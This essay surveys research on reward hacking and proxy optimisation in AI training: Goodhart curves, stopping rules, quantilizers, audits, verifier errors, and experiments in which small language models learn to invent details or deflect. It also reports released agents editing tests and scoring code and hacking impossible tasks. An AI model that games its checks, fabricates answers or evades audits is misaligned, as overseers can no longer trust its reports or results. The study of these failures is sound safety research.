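In a 2023 experiment, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained proxy reward models on the judgements of a "gold standard" reward model, which stood in for the true objective, and then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold reward rose and then fell, which became the expected pattern. The fall was gentler when the proxies were larger or had more training data.

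Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of two open reward models, including Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normal. A search for inputs with extremely high scores found only ones that required a large KL divergence for a small gain. Using the best of them 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. If tails were light and error was independent of quality, the 2023 declines should not have happened. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that error and quality were not independent in those experiments, but they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails or that a better search would have found higher scores.

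Declines were less common in later tests where true reward meant a correct answer. Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics questions and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, there was no statistically clear decline up to n = 256. When one model, Tulu, was given only the answers, correctness on the harder set peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, and had fallen 6 percentage points by n = 256. In public data covering a wider range of tasks, with 32 answers per prompt, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation.

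These results suggest that the 2023 curves depend on the particular proxies and tasks. They do not show what happens at larger n, and they only test selection among a fixed model's answers. Training can move a model towards outputs that it would almost never have produced before, and on which nobody has checked the proxy.

### When an agent runs into a wall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the rise and fall geometrically for agents that act over many steps. As in Skalse and colleagues' proof, each policy is a point located by its visit counts. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides.

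On the earlier map, true reward increases towards the north and proxy reward towards the north-east. An agent seeking proxy reward in open country walks north-east, and after 10 km it has gained 10 units of proxy reward and 7.1 of true reward. Then it meets a wall that runs 20 degrees south of east. The quickest way to gain more proxy reward is now to follow the wall, which adds 4.2 units of proxy reward over the next 10 km but loses 3.4 of true reward (own calculation). If the wall had run slightly north of east, both rewards would have kept rising.

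The environment limits what the agent can do, and these limits act as walls. If the directions of the proxy and true rewards differ by less than 90 degrees, true reward rises until the agent meets the first wall. Each wall turns the agent and may send it in a direction that lowers true reward. With more optimisation the agent meets more walls, and a larger angle between the two rewards makes a harmful turn more likely.

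Karwowski and colleagues trained policies in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. They drew pairs of random reward functions and blended them to make proxies at various angles from the true reward. As optimisation pressure increased, true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. Almost all imperfect proxies misrank some policies, even near-optimal ones, yet in the other cases full optimisation did at least as well as any weaker pressure they tried. The percentage depends on how they sampled rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often the reward functions that developers write would fail.

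### Stopping early, and what it costs

The geometry also yields a stopping rule, which requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop as soon as the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain per unit from moving straight in the proxy's direction.

On the map, following the wall yields 0.42 proxy reward per kilometre, compared with 1 in open country. If the developer knows only that the angle is at most 45 degrees, the threshold is 0.71 and the agent stops at the wall. If the limit is 20 degrees, the threshold is 0.34 and the agent continues along it. This is safe because a reward that increases in any direction within 20 degrees of north-east also increases along this wall (own calculation).

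Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule stops training before the reward could decline under any reward function within the angle θ of the proxy. If the gain per unit of distance never increases during training, which holds for steepest ascent, the rule also picks the policy on the training path with the highest worst-case reward. In their experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against every true reward that θ allows. If the true reward on the map rose towards the east, still 45 degrees from the proxy, the agent would stop at a wall that it should have followed. The guarantee is also lost if the developer sets θ too low.

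Few language model developers could estimate θ reliably. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements, the same kind of information that HedgeTune needs.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a way of limiting optimisation. A quantilizer ranks the actions a starting policy might take by their proxy reward, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how likely the starting policy was to take each action.

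This multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so the average harm is at most 1/q times the starting policy's. If the starting policy deletes a user's files once in a million tasks, a quantilizer with q = 1% does so at most once in 10,000 tasks, however wrong the proxy is about deletion. Best-of-100 has the same limit, because drawing 100 actions makes any particular action at most 100 times as likely to appear. A KL penalty sets no such limit. In the heavy-tailed example above, a KL divergence of 0.02 allowed a billionfold increase in probability (own calculation).

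A quantilizer can still choose badly. Kwa and colleagues study an agent that follows essentially the same rule, picking at random among outputs that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed error eliminates the gain here too. In the example with a flawed top 5%, drawing from the top 22% works best and earns a true reward of 0.78, compared with at most 0.72 for best-of-n. Drawing from the top 1% earns only 0.10 (own calculation).

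The bound also assumes that the starting policy is fairly safe and that the quantilizer chooses whole courses of action. If it instead picks from the top 1% at each of five steps, a harmful sequence can become 100⁵, or ten billion, times more likely (own calculation). A limit on each step therefore gives very little protection when an agent takes hundreds of steps.

### Limits on capability

Marklund and colleagues make the most ambitious claim about limiting optimisation. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, they argue that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe they predict and also "yields valuable outcomes".

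Their prediction of catastrophe rests on a lower bound on the information that a safe proxy must contain. The bound equals a measure of how much better the proxy must do than a random goal, divided by the chance that a capable agent can bring about a given outcome. Suppose a score below 0.5 counts as catastrophic, a random goal scores about 0.01, and no particular outcome is achievable in more than one environment in a billion. The designer must then supply at least 2.3 billion bits, over 2,000 times what a million human comparisons can convey (own calculation).

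The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one flood is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward. The bound then depends on the chance of reaching any outcome in the group, which they argue could be just as small. If a capable agent could reach a typical group half the time, however, the bound would fall from 2.3 billion bits to about 5 (own calculation). Whether the theorem is alarming therefore depends on how well a reward learned from some outcomes carries over to others, which the theorem does not establish.

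Their result on limited capability, which they call Goldilocks' Law, applies to an agent that starts from the best policies available without any knowledge of the environment. A penalty keeps the agent near those policies, and weakening the penalty increases the optimisation pressure. The theorem shows that if some of the starting policies are better than others, some proxy and some level of pressure will improve on the starting point, however little information the designer can supply.

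This is a weaker claim than the summary suggests. The theorem doesn't cover every proxy a developer might have, and it doesn't give the size of the gain or a way to find the right pressure. It holds for the same reason as the best-of-2 result, which is that a slight push towards a proxy helps slightly if the proxy correlates with the true reward over the starting policies (own observation). A gain that small could be worthless in practice. Limiting capability also gives up whatever a stronger agent could have achieved with a better objective, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge.

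## Designs that shrink or remove the shortfall

Wang and Huang prove their main result for a fixed evaluation, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove theirs for a fixed proxy. But developers can choose what to measure and revise it after seeing the results. In some models this is enough to remove the shortfall completely, but every such design needs information that a fixed score doesn't supply.

### Checking one quality at random

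Suppose an assistant's answers have ten quality dimensions and the developer can afford to check one per task. If it is always the same one, an agent that follows only the evaluation (λ = 1) neglects the other nine. The developer could instead wait until the agent has finished, pick a dimension at random and reward it at ten times its true weight. The expected reward is then:

(1/10) × 10w₁q₁ + … + (1/10) × 10w₁₀q₁₀ = w₁q₁ + … + w₁₀q₁₀

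The expected reward equals the true objective, so an agent that maximises it chooses the first-best at any λ (own calculation). Each evaluation still covers only a tenth of the dimensions, as Axiom 2 of the 2026 paper allows. Proposition 1 doesn't apply because every dimension has its true weight when averaged over the draws. The result also holds if effort on one quality improves another, since expected reward equals the true objective for any output, however the agent produced it.

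The agent must not be able to predict which dimension will be drawn. Suppose all ten dimensions matter equally, quality is the square root of effort, and the prompt reveals that one dimension has a 50% chance of selection. If the developer still multiplies every weight by ten, an agent at λ = 1 puts 90% of its effort into that dimension and loses 40% of the first-best value. If the agent knows the draw for certain, it loses 68%. The developer can safely use unequal chances by dividing each weight by the chance of selection that the agent faces, so the weight of a dimension with a 50% chance is only doubled (own calculation).

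The developer must also be able to name and measure every dimension. If one of the ten cannot be measured and the developer rotates among the other nine, the agent at λ = 1 gives the tenth no effort and loses 5%. Qualities that matter only in combination must be checked together. For instance, if undocumented features are useless, checking features and documentation separately would reward features that nobody can use.

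Scoring each answer on a random subset of checks makes the reward noisier. Suppose one policy passes nine of ten checks and another passes eight. Inspecting one answer from each policy in full takes ten checks per policy and shows the difference exactly. With one random check per answer, each reward is either 10 or 0, and it takes about 100 checks per policy before the gap in average reward is twice its standard error. Running five of the ten checks per answer instead of one cuts the standard deviation of the second policy's reward from 4 to 1.3 (own calculation).

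Rare checks make this worse. If the developer checks a dimension once in 1,000 tasks, there is a 61% chance that 500 tasks will include no check of it (own calculation). Random measurement also reduces only the number of checks the developer runs. The developer must still design and validate a check for every dimension, and the evaluation budget in Wang and Huang's second proposition includes that work.

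### Rewarding the measurable less

If the developer can't measure an important quality at all, they can reward the measurable ones less. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, strong pay for one task can draw effort away from another, as with the teachers and the contractor. This can justify fixed wages even where the employer has good objective measures and workers respond strongly to incentives. Economists had previously explained weak incentives mostly by workers' dislike of pay that depends on luck.

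The nearest counterpart in training is to give the measured score less influence over the model's behaviour. A developer can reduce the score's weight relative to other training signals, increase the penalty for moving away from the starting model, or use the early stopping and quantilizers described in the previous section.

Suppose accuracy and candour matter equally, but the developer can measure only accuracy. Before this stage of training, the model gives accuracy a weight of 0.2 and candour a weight of 0.5. The reward adds to the weight on accuracy. The model has 100 units of effort, and quality is again the square root of effort (own calculation).

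| Weight added to accuracy | Effort on accuracy and candour | Loss compared with first-best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14 and 86 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 50 and 50 | none |
| 1 | 85 and 15 | 8% |
| 5 | 99 and 1 | 23% |

The best reward is weak but not zero. To find it, developers need to know what the model would do without the reward, which they can only estimate. Weak rewards also work only by preserving a tendency the model already has. If the model's initial weight on candour were 0, it would put everything into accuracy at every reward strength, and the loss would be 29%.

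The table leaves out the main drawback of weak rewards, which is that a strongly rewarded model may become more capable. If the reward of 1 also increased the model's effective budget from 100 to 150 units, the true value would be 13% higher than with the ideal weak reward and 100 units (own calculation). Weak rewards therefore make most sense where the unmeasured quality is important and strong training would add little skill.

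### Updating the proxy

A developer who can watch the agent work can change the proxy before much harm occurs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that a person observes the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the agent off.

Without further assumptions, an agent could sacrifice a huge amount of an attribute omitted from its reward for a tiny gain in a rewarded one before the person has time to react. The best guaranteed result is then a gain of zero, from switching the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which lowers an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for a rewarded one. An efficient content recommender might still reduce diversity, but only to increase a rewarded attribute such as ad revenue.

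The person then rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those where a small increase adds the most true value per unit of resources. The new proxy is the true objective with all other attributes held at their current levels. Close to the current state, any efficient change that raises this proxy also raises the true value, because the agent trades attributes that matter less at the margin for ones that matter more. If the agent changes the world slowly enough, the person can update the proxy before this stops being true, and the true value rises each period.

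The improvement can be small. Suppose the recommender divides 100 units of attention among its four attributes, each worth the square root of the units it receives, and the designers can reward two attributes at a time. Ad revenue and engagement quality start with 5 units each, diversity with 10 and community well-being with 80, for a true value of 16.6. The designers reward the first two. In the worst case, the system takes attention only from diversity until all three have 6.7 units. This raises the true value to only 16.7, out of a possible 20, and the guarantee ends because three attributes are now tied for the highest sensitivity and the designers can reward only two (own calculation).

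Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell obtain a stronger result if the agent can also leave every unrewarded attribute unchanged. The person then repeatedly rewards the most and least sensitive attributes together, and the world converges to the best possible state. Both results assume that the true objective has diminishing returns and that the cost function is convex. In the example, three updates raise the true value from 16.6 to 18.4, then 19.4, then 19.99 (own calculation).

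This removes the shortfall even though no proxy includes more than two of the four attributes. But the designers have to rank all four by sensitivity before choosing two, so someone must still think of well-being and judge how much it matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to keep an agent from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. They also require that the agent not hinder the person's ability to change the proxy.

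### Repairing a reward from comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses comparisons of behaviour instead of this knowledge of sensitivities. In one test case, a designer rewards self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic, hoping to reduce congestion. The cars learn to block the on-ramp so that traffic already on the motorway moves faster.

The repair method has people compare runs of this optimised policy with runs of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. It then learns a correction to add to the original reward, trains a new policy on the corrected reward and repeats the process. The learning rule changes rewards little where the original reward agreed with people's choices. Where they disagreed, it favours lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one, because designers' errors tend to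 be overoptimistic.

The main theorem is that if the optimised policy is the same in two successive rounds, it does at least as well on the true objective as the reference policy. The proof relies on regret, which is how much a run loses through choices worse than the best available. The theorem assumes that people always prefer the run with less regret, and that they compare every possible run of one policy with every possible run of the other. It also assumes that the repaired reward fits every recorded preference.

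Because the policy is optimal for the repaired reward, its runs have zero regret under that reward, the lowest possible. If people had preferred a reference run to one of the optimised policy's runs, the repaired reward would contradict a recorded preference. Every run of the optimised policy therefore has no more true regret than any run of the reference policy, and averaging over runs gives the theorem.

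This rules out a decline relative to the reference policy, but not a shortfall. If the reference policy is bad, the guarantee is weak. The theorem also doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing. According to the paper, it is unclear whether people judge whole runs by regret. People also can't express a preference about a quality they don't notice in the comparison, so problems with that quality go uncorrected.

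A second pair of theorems addresses the shortfall for a version of the method that deliberately explores uncertain options. The total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as the square root of T, so running four times as many rounds roughly halves the average shortfall per round. These theorems allow for random errors in people's preferences, but they require the true value of a run to be a weighted sum of known features. This requirement is similar to the one for random measurement, where the developer must be able to name every dimension.

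The experiments used the version without deliberate exploration, in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and a simple gardening task. The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four. The preferences came from the true reward with some random noise, not from people. Because of the noise, the experiments didn't satisfy the first theorem's assumption of error-free choices. In the insulin simulation, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse.

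### Staying where the proxy is reliable

Developers may also have evidence that a proxy works for ordinary behaviour but be unable to correct it for other behaviour. The definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues covers this case because it requires only that the proxy correlate with the true reward over a base policy's behaviour. For example, average speed correlates with shorter journeys under normal human driving. But people hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so the correlation is not evidence that the proxy works for cars that do.

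If r is the correlation, they prove that:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)

Each gain is the improvement in a reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. For each situation and action, we divide how often the new policy visits that situation and takes that action by how often the base policy does. The divergence is the average of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. For example, a policy that keeps only half of the base policy's behaviour and does each part of it twice as often has a divergence of 1.

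The proxy gain can never exceed √χ² (own calculation). To guarantee an improvement, the gain must be at least 60% of this maximum when the correlation r is 0.8, and 95% when r is 0.3. Hardly any policy change is therefore guaranteed to be an improvement when the correlation is weak. The theorem gives no guarantee if the new policy does something the base policy never does.

The bound is still useful because developers can calculate its right-hand side from the proxy alone once they have estimated r. If that side is positive, the true reward has improved. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward during training. They show that penalising differences in the policy's choices at each step can't provide a similar bound in general. For example, a controller that gives slightly less insulin each time makes nearly the same choices as before, but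 the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range.

The table shows the median true reward in three of their simulations (higher is better). The last column is the share of the possible gain over the base policy that the χ² penalty achieved (own calculation).

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, χ² penalty | Trained on true reward | Share of possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
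| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 | 16% |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |

The penalty prevented a decline in every case, but in the pandemic simulation most of the shortfall remained. These figures also somewhat overstate the benefit, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose it that way.

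### Training against a whole set of rewards

The same correlation is compatible with many different true rewards. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. For each policy, they calculate which reward with the assumed correlation would make that policy look worst, and then improve the policy against that reward. The calculation has an exact solution, which gives a new bound:

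true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

The table compares the two bounds for r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation (own calculation).

| χ² divergence | Guaranteed gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed gain, Liu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

The new bound is never lower, and it is much higher for policies that raise the proxy about as efficiently as possible. But both bounds become positive once the proxy gain exceeds √(1 − r²) × √χ² (own calculation), so the robust version doesn't certify any policy that the earlier bound would reject. It improves the choice among the policies that both would certify.

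Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the earlier method, with similar true reward. The main danger is excessive caution, since the set may contain rewards that nobody would hold. A second version of their method restricts the set to weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration, and shows which weights would hurt the policy most. Its performance fell on features missing from training.

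Both versions need a value for r, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the best one. They tried several and kept the value that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Some trained policies also did things that the reference policy never did. The correlation gives no information about such behaviour, and in theory its worst-case reward has no lower limit, so they excluded those runs from the worst-case scores and reported separately how often they occurred.

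### When a checker covers everything

Formal verification, which Wang and Huang allow as an exception, comes closest to removing the gap between the proxy and the true objective. A developer writes a precise specification, and a checker accepts a program only if it comes with a valid proof that the program meets the specification.

Full coverage requires a specification that includes everything the developer cares about, as well as a reliable checker. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof is valid. If the specification also requires the output to contain the same items as the input, the program has to sort. A single pass-or-fail result then matches the true objective, provided the developer cares only about correct sorting. The program may still be unbearably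 slow or impossible to maintain, because the specification doesn't cover speed or readability.

Formal verification requires work to write a specification and produce a proof, and many tasks can't be specified precisely. Nobody can list in advance every condition that a good research report or a kind reply must satisfy. Developers therefore often use automatic verifiers that take less work, which run a program on some tests or compare an answer with a known solution, but these can accept wrong answers.

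### Errors that the verifier accepts

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Reward then rises whenever the verifier accepts more answers, even if fewer answers are correct. For example, if the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 90% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 50%, the share of all answers that are correct falls from 48% to 45% (own calculation).

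Correctness can improve even when the verifier is imperfect. Under the idealised training rule that Shapira and colleagues use, correct answers and errors that the verifier accepts earn the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. Their ratio stays constant, and correctness rises along with acceptance (own calculation). But a real model's answers share parameters, so learning one answer changes the probability of others. Moya and colleagues identify two effects that can make the share of errors grow. First, accepted errors influence training in proportion to how common they already are. Second, changes that raise the probability of correct answers relative to rejected ones may raise that of accepted errors even more, though they may also have the opposite effect.

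In one of their simulations, correctness rose throughout when errors initially made up 10% of accepted answers. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The hint made the error unusually easy to learn, so this result is weak evidence of how far correctness would fall with ordinary verifiers.

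The developer can't tell from the training record alone whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers. Suppose that in one world every accepted answer is correct, and in another some are wrong. If the verifier accepts the same answers in both, the rewards, the model and the whole record are the same. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using only this record can distinguish the two worlds. They also prove that no method of adjusting training using only this record can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers.

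These results concern guarantees that hold however the accepted answers are divided into right and wrong. Developers usually know something about which accepted answers are wrong. For example, an engineer who sees a program that just lists the expected test outputs knows it is a cheat, even if the verifier accepts it. The proofs allow for such knowledge but show that it has to come from outside the verifier.

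Moya and colleagues add audits, which reveal whether particular accepted answers are correct. Their correction lowers the probability of errors found in audits without slowing the rise in acceptance. The probability of acceptance is the sum of the probabilities of correct answers and accepted errors, so any probability taken from the errors goes to correct answers. The theorem assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model still makes and that the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the verifier's reward. It applies to idealised continuous training, though in the digit task auditing a quarter of accepted answers was enough to reach 95.2% correctness.

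Random auditing is a simpler scheme that uses the same arithmetic as random measurement. Suppose the verifier gives a reward of 1 for each accepted answer, and the developer audits a random quarter of accepted answers and deducts 4 for each error found. An accepted error then has an expected reward of 1 − 4/4 = 0, and a correct answer keeps its reward of 1. If the auditor misses half of all errors at random, a deduction of 8 brings the expected reward for an error back to 0. But if the auditor always misses one kind of error, that kind keeps its reward of 1 however large the deduction is (own calculation).

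## What experiments on language models show

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (October 2026) is the closest test of the 2026 theory so far. Wang and colleagues (not the team of Wang and Huang) trained small language models against flawed reward models and measured how much of the rise in proxy reward reflected better answers. The models ended up worse than one trained on a better reward, but their overall quality levelled off instead of collapsing.

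### How much of the gain was real

The experiment used open models with 1 to 2 billion parameters from three families: Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of two larger reward models to represent true quality, and called this average the gold reward. They used it to label the better answer in each of more than 100,000 pairs, then trained the proxy reward models on samples of these pairs.

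The Qwen proxy was more accurate than the others when trained on the same amount of data, so it was trained on fewer pairs. In the main runs, the Qwen and Llama proxies each picked the better answer in 79.8% of unseen pairs. Differences between the trained models should therefore reflect which errors each proxy makes rather than how many.

They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model against each proxy for 600 steps, with a KL penalty, and ran each of the four combinations three times. The unbacked share, which they call the capture index, is 1 minus the ratio of the rise in gold reward to the rise in proxy reward, both in standard deviations. If the proxy reward rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, then 40% of the proxy gain is unbacked.

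The last three columns of the table come from two separate tests, each run before and after training. One consisted of 300 factual questions. The other consisted of questions about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, novels and other things. An honest model would say it can't verify that these exist.

| Model and proxy | Unbacked share | Correct answers | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details |
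| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen model, Qwen proxy | 41% | 41% → 35% | 10% → 10% | 83% → 97% |
| Llama model, Qwen proxy | 61% | 35% → 30% | 21% → 10% | 95% → 100% |
| Qwen model, Llama proxy | 43% | 41% → 21% | 10% → 67% | 83% → 17% |
| Llama model, Llama proxy | 66% | 35% → 2% | 21% → 98% | 95% → 30% |

In one run of the first combination, gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while proxy reward kept rising. In the main runs, gold reward ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. There is little evidence for this, since gold reward fell by only 0.07 standard deviations in the one run with a weaker penalty.

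Only part of the unbacked gain is evidence that the models learned to exploit the proxy. Before training, each proxy's scores correlated with the gold reward at about 0.71. If the errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, a rise of 1 in proxy reward would on average bring a rise of 0.71 in gold reward, so 29% of any gain would be unbacked. Best-of-n selection, which doesn't train the model, came close to this, with an unbacked share that averaged 31% over the same four combinations at a KL divergence of 4 (own calculation). The sign of learned exploitation is that the unbacked share kept growing during training, from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600 in the run just described.

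More accurate proxies reduced the problem. With best-of-64 selection, the average unbacked share fell from 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs to 17% for those trained on 80,000. It made little difference whether the proxy and the model came from the same family.

### Two proxies that did not check facts

Neither proxy reliably distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When the model adopted a wrong answer suggested by a user, the proxy reward was about the same as when it did not, but the gold reward was 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower.

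The proxies differed in what they rewarded instead. When the starting models answered questions about things that don't exist, the Qwen proxy scored answers with invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than answers that admitted uncertainty. Models trained to score well on it answered nearly everything and invented details almost every time. But the starting models already invented details in 83% and 95% of cases, so the training mostly strengthened an existing tendency.

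The Llama proxy rewarded displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look an answer up. Models trained against it left most factual questions unanswered, even easy ones. They also invented far fewer details, but this isn't evidence of greater honesty, because the proxy rewards deflection equally whether or not the model knows the answer. The Qwen model did become more reliable when it answered, with 64% of its answers correct, compared with 46% before training (own calculation).

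A developer could not have predicted all of this from the proxy's scores on the starting models. The Llama proxy also scored invention 0.56 higher than honest uncertainty on the Llama model's starting answers, yet training against that proxy made invention much rarer, probably because a third behaviour, deflection, scored higher than either. A developer who wants to predict the effect of training has to know how the proxy scores the behaviour that training eventually produces, which may be uncommon at the start.

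Sycophancy did not grow. The tendency to switch to a wrong answer after a user suggested it stayed within 9 percentage points of its starting level in every combination. Wang and colleagues conclude that training amplifies the faults a proxy rewards and does not change those it merely fails to detect. They conjecture that sycophancy would have grown if the proxy had rewarded agreement, as it did after the GPT-4o update.

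Formatting and length accounted for some of the rest. Removing headings, lists and bold type from the answers of the Qwen model trained on the Qwen proxy eliminated 35% of its unbacked gain. Under the Llama proxy, formatting accounted for at most 4%, and lists of external resources accounted for more. Formatting also became more common during preference training in three public series of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, so the pattern is not limited to very small models.

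### How the results compare with the theory

Proposition 1 of the 2026 paper predicts a shortfall from the first-best. Wang and colleagues approximated the first-best by training the Qwen model directly on the gold reward for the same number of steps. Two judge models from another family then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's. They preferred the gold-trained model 75.7% of the time and the proxy-trained one 66.6% of the time. A model compared with itself would score 50%, so training on the proxy achieved about 65% of the improvement that training on the gold reward did. Measuring improvement by gold reward instead gives nearly the same figure, 68% (own calculation).

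Training clearly fell short, missing about a third of the available gain, but there was little decline. The unbacked share, which measures something different, was 41%.

Correctness fell in all four combinations, which also fits the theory, since neither proxy measured it. This result goes further than Proposition 1, which doesn't predict that an unmeasured quality will fall below its starting level. Behaviour also differed between the two proxies, which fits the idea that agents put effort into the qualities whose reward is high relative to their true weight.

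Sycophancy fits the theory less well. The proxies didn't measure whether models resisted wrong suggestions, so the theory predicts that models would put less effort into resisting them and more into the qualities that the proxies rewarded, but resistance hardly changed. Perhaps resisting a suggestion uses no resource that longer or better formatted answers need. The prediction would then fail because the two don't compete, whereas the attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model do.

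The assumption of a fixed budget is doubtful here as well, because average answers grew from about 220 tokens to between 308 and 847. The models could therefore add what the proxy rewarded without removing anything else. Most of the theory's quantities remain untested. The experiment did not estimate the alignment gap λ, vary the number of quality dimensions the proxy measured, or give the models tools.

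The experiments used small models, so the results may not hold for larger ones. A larger model might find exploits that these models missed. But Wang and colleagues think the Llama models had higher unbacked shares because they started out weaker and had less real quality to gain from training, which suggests that stronger models might have lower shares.

The learned gold reward is a more serious limit because it is itself a proxy. If it and the trained reward models all score answers with some bad habit highly, that habit counts as real quality. Wang and colleagues tried a common safeguard, rewarding each answer with the lower of the two proxies' scores. With it, gold reward rose from 1.67 to 1.78, but the judges' preference for the trained model fell from 66.6% to 61.4%, so someone who looked only at gold reward would have concluded that the safeguard worked.

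### Frequent audits and rare fines

Wang and colleagues also tested audits on the Qwen model and Qwen proxy. An audited answer received its gold reward instead of its proxy reward, minus a penalty for unbacked reward above a tolerance. They scaled the penalty so that its expected value was the same at every audit rate. For example, an answer whose unbacked reward was 0.5 above the tolerance would have an expected penalty of 0.5 points. It would lose 25 points if audited at a rate of one in 50, or 2.5 points if audited at a rate of one in 5.

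| Training reward | Share of answers audited | Judges prefer trained model to starting model | Gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy only | none | 66.6% | 1.67 |
| Rare audits, severe fines | 2% | 67.2% | 1.72 |
| Medium | 5% | 70.9% | 1.71 |
| Frequent audits, mild fines | 20% | 71.4% | 1.90 |
| Audits where two proxies disagree | 8% | 73.1% | 1.67 |
| Gold reward only | 100% | 75.7% | 2.24 |
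| Proxy with length penalty | none | 60.4% | 1.27 |

The judges' preference rose by about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Nearly all of the improvement came between auditing 2% and 5% of answers, and the difference between 5% and 20% is too small to mean much with three runs each. Auditing 5% of answers closed 47% of the gap between training on the proxy and training on the gold reward, while rare audits closed 7% (own calculation).

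In theory, random measurement works for an agent that maximises its expected reward. But training uses a limited sample, and when audits were rare, a few heavily fined answers dominated each update. More frequent audits also put more gold reward into training, which alone could have explained the result. To test this, Wang and colleagues audited 5% of answers without imposing any fines. The judges' preference rose only to 68.0%, so most of the effect at that frequency seems to come from the fines.

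Auditing the answers that the Qwen proxy scored much higher than the Llama proxy did gave the best result of any partial auditing, but per audit it was about as effective as random selection. It also raised the share of audited answers from the planned 5% to 8%, because the two proxies disagreed more often as the model changed. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, as if the model were learning to avoid audits, but the difference from random audits was within the margin of error.

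### How often released models hack

Experiments on small models can't show how often the most capable models hack. Tests of those models usually count cases of cheating, where a model gets credit for a task without doing what the evaluator intended. In late 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, listed several cases in which agents had edited tests and scoring code, or had found the fix for a software bug by searching the project's later history. The company Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked the site that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

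Tasks that are impossible without cheating, like those in *ImpossibleBench*, give a cleaner rate. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's report on its tests of a model), gives these figures for two models from early 2026:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
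| The same, with a prompt against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| The same, with a prompt against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

*ImpossibleBench* found that more capable models generally hack more, but the newer model hacked less on all four tests, so greater capability doesn't have to bring more hacking. Telling the model not to hack reduced hacking in three cases out of four, but much of it remained. These results may not hold for later models.

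These rates measure how often a model hacks when it cannot complete a task honestly, a situation that is probably rare in ordinary use. If one task in 100 were impossible and a model hacked 37.5% of those and no others, its overall rate would be about 0.4% (own calculation). The rate also does not measure severity, and in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents' conduct in a single evaluation mattered more than any average.

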